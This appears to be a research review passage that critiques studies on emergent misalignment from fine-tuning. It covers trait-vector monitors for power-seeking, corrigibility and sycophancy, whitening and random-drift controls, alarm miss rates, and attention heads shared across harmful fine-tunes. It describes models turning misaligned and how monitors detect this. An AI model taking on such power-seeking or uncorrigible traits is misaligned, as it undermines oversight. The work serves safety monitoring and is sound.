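Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, checked whether overlap between their traits could explain a dominant component. They wanted an alarm for emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, so they chose seven traits that matter for safety: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence.

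For each trait, they combined five system prompts for it and five against it with 30 questions. They recorded the activations at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. The vectors therefore reflect how a model processes an instruction to have the trait, and may not match how it behaves when it shows the trait.

The prompts build in some of the overlap. One prompt for the low end of power-seeking tells the model that it is "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", which favours opposite directions for power-seeking and corrigibility. Nghiem and colleagues put confidence with the bad traits, although most people would call it a virtue. These are the average cosines:

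| Model | Among the four good traits | Between good and bad | Among the three bad traits | Among the bad traits, if there were one shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | −0.381 | 0.294 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.384 | −0.336 | 0.207 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | −0.202 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.381 | −0.454 | 0.367 | 0.54 |

The last column gives the cosine among the bad traits that the one-direction model predicts if the traits within each group have similar loadings. It is the second column squared, then divided by the first. In all four models, the measured cosine is lower. Uneven loadings could explain modest gaps, but the average cosine among Qwen's bad traits is close to zero.

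Qwen also has some pairs with the wrong sign for a single good-versus-bad axis, as shown by comparing the averages in the table with the average absolute cosine. The wrong-signed cosines add up to about 0.5 in Qwen and to almost nothing in the other three models.

The same figures imply that, without centring, the first component of the trait vectors explains at least 30% of the variance in Qwen, 43% in Mistral, 46% in Llama and 50% in Gemma. Seven unrelated traits would give 14%. The shared factor is therefore sizeable, but the list had no clearly neutral traits, so other factors had little chance to explain as much of the variance.

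The paper's main result is about the drift that fine-tuning causes. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times on each of four datasets, making 48 runs. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes obeys harmful requests. After each run, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each of the seven trait vectors, which gave seven numbers per run.

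The first component of those 48 lists explained 78.6% of the variance. Harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52) had the largest positive loadings, while power-seeking and confidence had negative loadings of about −0.3 each. This component describes how training runs differ, so one component would dominate if fine-tuning always pushed a model in the same direction, even if the seven trait vectors were all at right angles.

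The component was stable when Nghiem and colleagues changed the data but kept the same traits. Leaving out any one dataset gave a component with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more to the original, and using random subsets of the system prompts gave at least 0.91.

They also removed traits one by one until only honesty remained. The component's cosine with the original fell to 0.95 with six traits, 0.70 with three and 0.30 with one, and they concluded that the structure degrades. But removing traits lowers the cosine even if the structure holds. A component built from three traits has no entries for the other four, so its cosine with the original can't exceed the length of the original's entries for those three, which is 0.70. At every step the reported cosine is within 0.001 of its maximum, so the component hardly changed on the traits that remained. It holds up better in this test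 than they concluded, although every remaining trait was also a safety trait.

### Three controls on the drift

Overlapping traits can create a dominant component by themselves. Suppose two trait vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and a model drifts at random. Movement along one trait also registers on the other, so the first component of the two readings explains 75% of their variance even though the drift has no preferred direction. Whitening corrects for this. If $G$ is the table of cosines between the traits and $\Delta$ is the list of readings for one run, the corrected readings are

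$$\tilde{\Delta} = G^{-1/2}\,\Delta$$

In the two-trait example, each component would then explain 50%. Nghiem and colleagues used whitening as one of three controls. The figures below are first-component shares, and each random-drift column gives the value that only 5% of random draws exceeded:

| Model | Seven traits | After whitening | Seven traits, random drift | Raw activations | Raw activations, random drift |
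|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% | 36.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 24.2% |
| All 48 runs | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% | – | – |

Whitening leaves a dominant component in every model. But when all the runs are combined, it lowers the share from 78.6% to 56.9%, so more than a quarter of the original 78.6% came from overlap between the traits.

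The random-drift control replaces each run's drift with a random direction of the same length and measures it on the same seven traits, 1,000 times. The real share for all 48 runs is 78.6%, which is 24.1 points above the control's 54.5% threshold, so the drift has structure. But the threshold is high, partly because the traits overlap and partly because a few long drifts can dominate a small set of runs, so a reader who sees 78.6% without this baseline will overestimate how surprising it is. The 54.5% is not a fair baseline for the whitened 56.9%, because the random draws still include the overlap that whitening removes.

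The third control leaves out the traits and computes components from the changes in the raw activations. The first component still explains far more of the variation than it would if the drift were random, and the first five together explain at least 96.9% in every model. Fine-tuning does move these models in only a few directions, but this control doesn't show that those directions are related to good and bad.

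Mistral's results suggest that the list of seven traits makes the drift look simpler than it is. The first component explains 37% of the raw drift but 94% of the same drift measured on those traits. Overlap between the traits isn't the main reason, since the share is still 90% after whitening. Reducing thousands of dimensions to seven would probably raise the share for many lists. A list of safety traits may raise it further because it mainly captures how fine-tuning affects safety.

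All three controls concern drift under training, so they can't show whether the trait vectors share a dominant factor. Whitening also removes the cosine similarities between the trait vectors, which are the main evidence on that question.

### Safety traits against neutral ones

Nghiem and colleagues also extracted vectors for verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. The first five are roughly value-neutral, while most people would prefer warmth and creativity to their opposites.

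They used each set of seven to predict how often a fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers. They tested the predictions on 468 snapshots from training runs on three new datasets. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 snapshots met that threshold. Predictions based on the safety traits missed 1.8% of the dangerous snapshots, compared with 36.9% for the mostly neutral traits and 43.9% for random directions.

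This is a good reason to build an alarm from safety traits, but it tests prediction rather than factor structure. The paper's other results show that the dominant component can be a weaker predictor than a single trait. Used alone, the component missed 18.9% of the dangerous snapshots, while honesty missed 2.8%. Two Llama runs had also drifted equally far along the component, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. To test the factor, the team could analyze all 14 traits together and see whether evaluation is still the dominant component, both among the trait vectors and in the drift.

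In another experiment, GPT-4o took the prompt behind each reckless story in a dataset about extreme sports and wrote a safety-conscious story in answer to it. The team fine-tuned all four models on each version. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 26.4% of answers were misaligned after training on the reckless stories, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the careful ones. The alarm missed 6.2% of dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

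Yet both the careful and the reckless sports stories moved the models along the dominant component. In Llama, the careful stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. Maths problems also moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as bad medical advice, but less far. If the component simply measured badness, careful sports stories and maths problems shouldn't push a model towards the bad end. It probably reflects, at least in part, what fine-tuning does to these models in general.

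A list of safety traits is right for a safety alarm, because the alarm only has to catch dangerous models and doesn't need to cover every way in which models differ. But the alarm can work well whether or not a good-versus-bad factor dominates, so its success isn't evidence that one does.

Including a few neutral traits might also help an alarm recognise harmless drift. When the team trained models for much longer on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the size of the dominant component wrongly flagged about 69% of the snapshots. The team largely fixed this without neutral traits, by including the number of training steps and adding a long harmless run to the alarm's training data.

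### Evidence that starts from fine-tuned models

Some researchers avoid trait lists by comparing models that have already become misaligned, as Soligo and colleagues did in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, then looked for a mechanism that the three resulting models shared. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the activations towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of the top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the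 financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar overlap between harmful domains in a model's parameters. Removing parameters linked to one harmful domain before fine-tuning also reduced the emergent misalignment from training on other harmful domains.

But the researchers still chose only harmful datasets. Choosing three kinds of bad advice is much like choosing three vices as the traits to study. The resulting models share harmfulness, but they also share the advice format and any general effects of fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may include differences in content or style. They also tested a model fine-tuned on harmless medical advice, and replacing the same heads barely changed its preferences. This suggests that the heads matter for misalignment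 in particular, but it doesn't show that misalignment is the main way fine-tuned models differ.

Nadaf's four subject areas have a similar limitation, because all four test the same trait, recklessness versus caution. Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, which is strong evidence that the subspace matters for misbehaviour. Removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

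Nadaf's measurements of the first training step show why harmless controls are necessary. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019). A scrambled version of the insecure code pushed it the most, with a cosine of 0.032.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the selection problem in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* by training on good, bad and neutral traits. In an early version of the project, they fine-tuned a base model separately on each of 24 traits and measured how its activations changed. All 276 cosines between these changes were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. About half the length of each change vector lay along an axis that all the fine-tunes shared. If the team had trained only on bad traits, the same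 positive cosines would have made the fine-tunes appear to converge on badness.

With the shared axis removed, behaviourally opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs of traits. Some of the axis may come from starting with a base model, which has to learn to answer like an assistant whatever the trait.

Their main experiment used behaviour instead of activations. They raised each trait in three models with system prompts, examples or two kinds of training, and scored every altered model on all 24 traits. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. For the 19 traits closest to human personality, this supported three factors in two models and four in the third, and they used three:

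- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- Agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spite
- Honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The factors matched across the models with congruences of at least 0.92, while only 5% of shuffled datasets exceeded 0.58. There seems to be more than one factor, since parallel analysis counts factors before rotation, but rotation could still have divided a larger general factor among the three. When only the runs that fine-tuned a model to raise a trait were included, parallel analysis supported just one or two factors, possibly because there were so few of these runs.

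Good traits didn't reliably rise together either. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models more punitive and more compliant with harmful requests. Some of this may again be a general effect of training, because one of the Qwen models also refused slightly fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user when the team fine-tuned it on data meant to elicit no particular trait.

### The strongest claim for each pattern of results

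The table assumes that the researcher had people rate the traits before extracting the vectors, and published the results both with and without centring.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The first component separates good from bad, but only one list has been tried | These traits have something in common in this model |
| The component survives dropping any trait or cluster, and redrawing lists from the same pool | Traits from this pool share a direction that doesn't depend on particular words |
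| Bad traits share a component, but good traits don't fall at its opposite end | The bad traits share something, which may be tone or unfamiliarity |
| Separate lists give similar variance shares but a much lower cosine than expected | Each list has a leading factor, and the two factors differ |
| Single components differ between lists, but the principal angles are small | The lists share a plane, with no single axis to name |
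| A component from one list puts new good and bad traits at opposite ends and neutral ones near the middle | The model has a direction that separates good traits from bad ones |
| The same, but a family of neutral traits forms a larger component | The good-versus-bad direction exists but doesn't dominate |
| The same, and it stays largest against neutral families of equal size that the model acts out equally well | The good-versus-bad factor is dominant among the kinds of traits sampled |
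| Loadings of new traits follow tone or similarity to the default more closely than moral ratings | The factor is mainly about tone or the Assistant's character |
| Loadings of new traits follow moral ratings even after allowing for tone, pleasantness, competence and the default | The factor is at least partly moral |
| Safety traits predict misbehaviour better than neutral traits do | Safety traits are useful for monitoring, whatever the size of the factor |
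| Harmful fine-tunes share a direction, with no harmless fine-tunes for comparison | These fine-tunes have a common effect, which may come from fine-tuning in general |
| Harmful fine-tunes share a direction that matched harmless ones lack | Harmful training has a common effect in this model, of unknown size relative to other differences |
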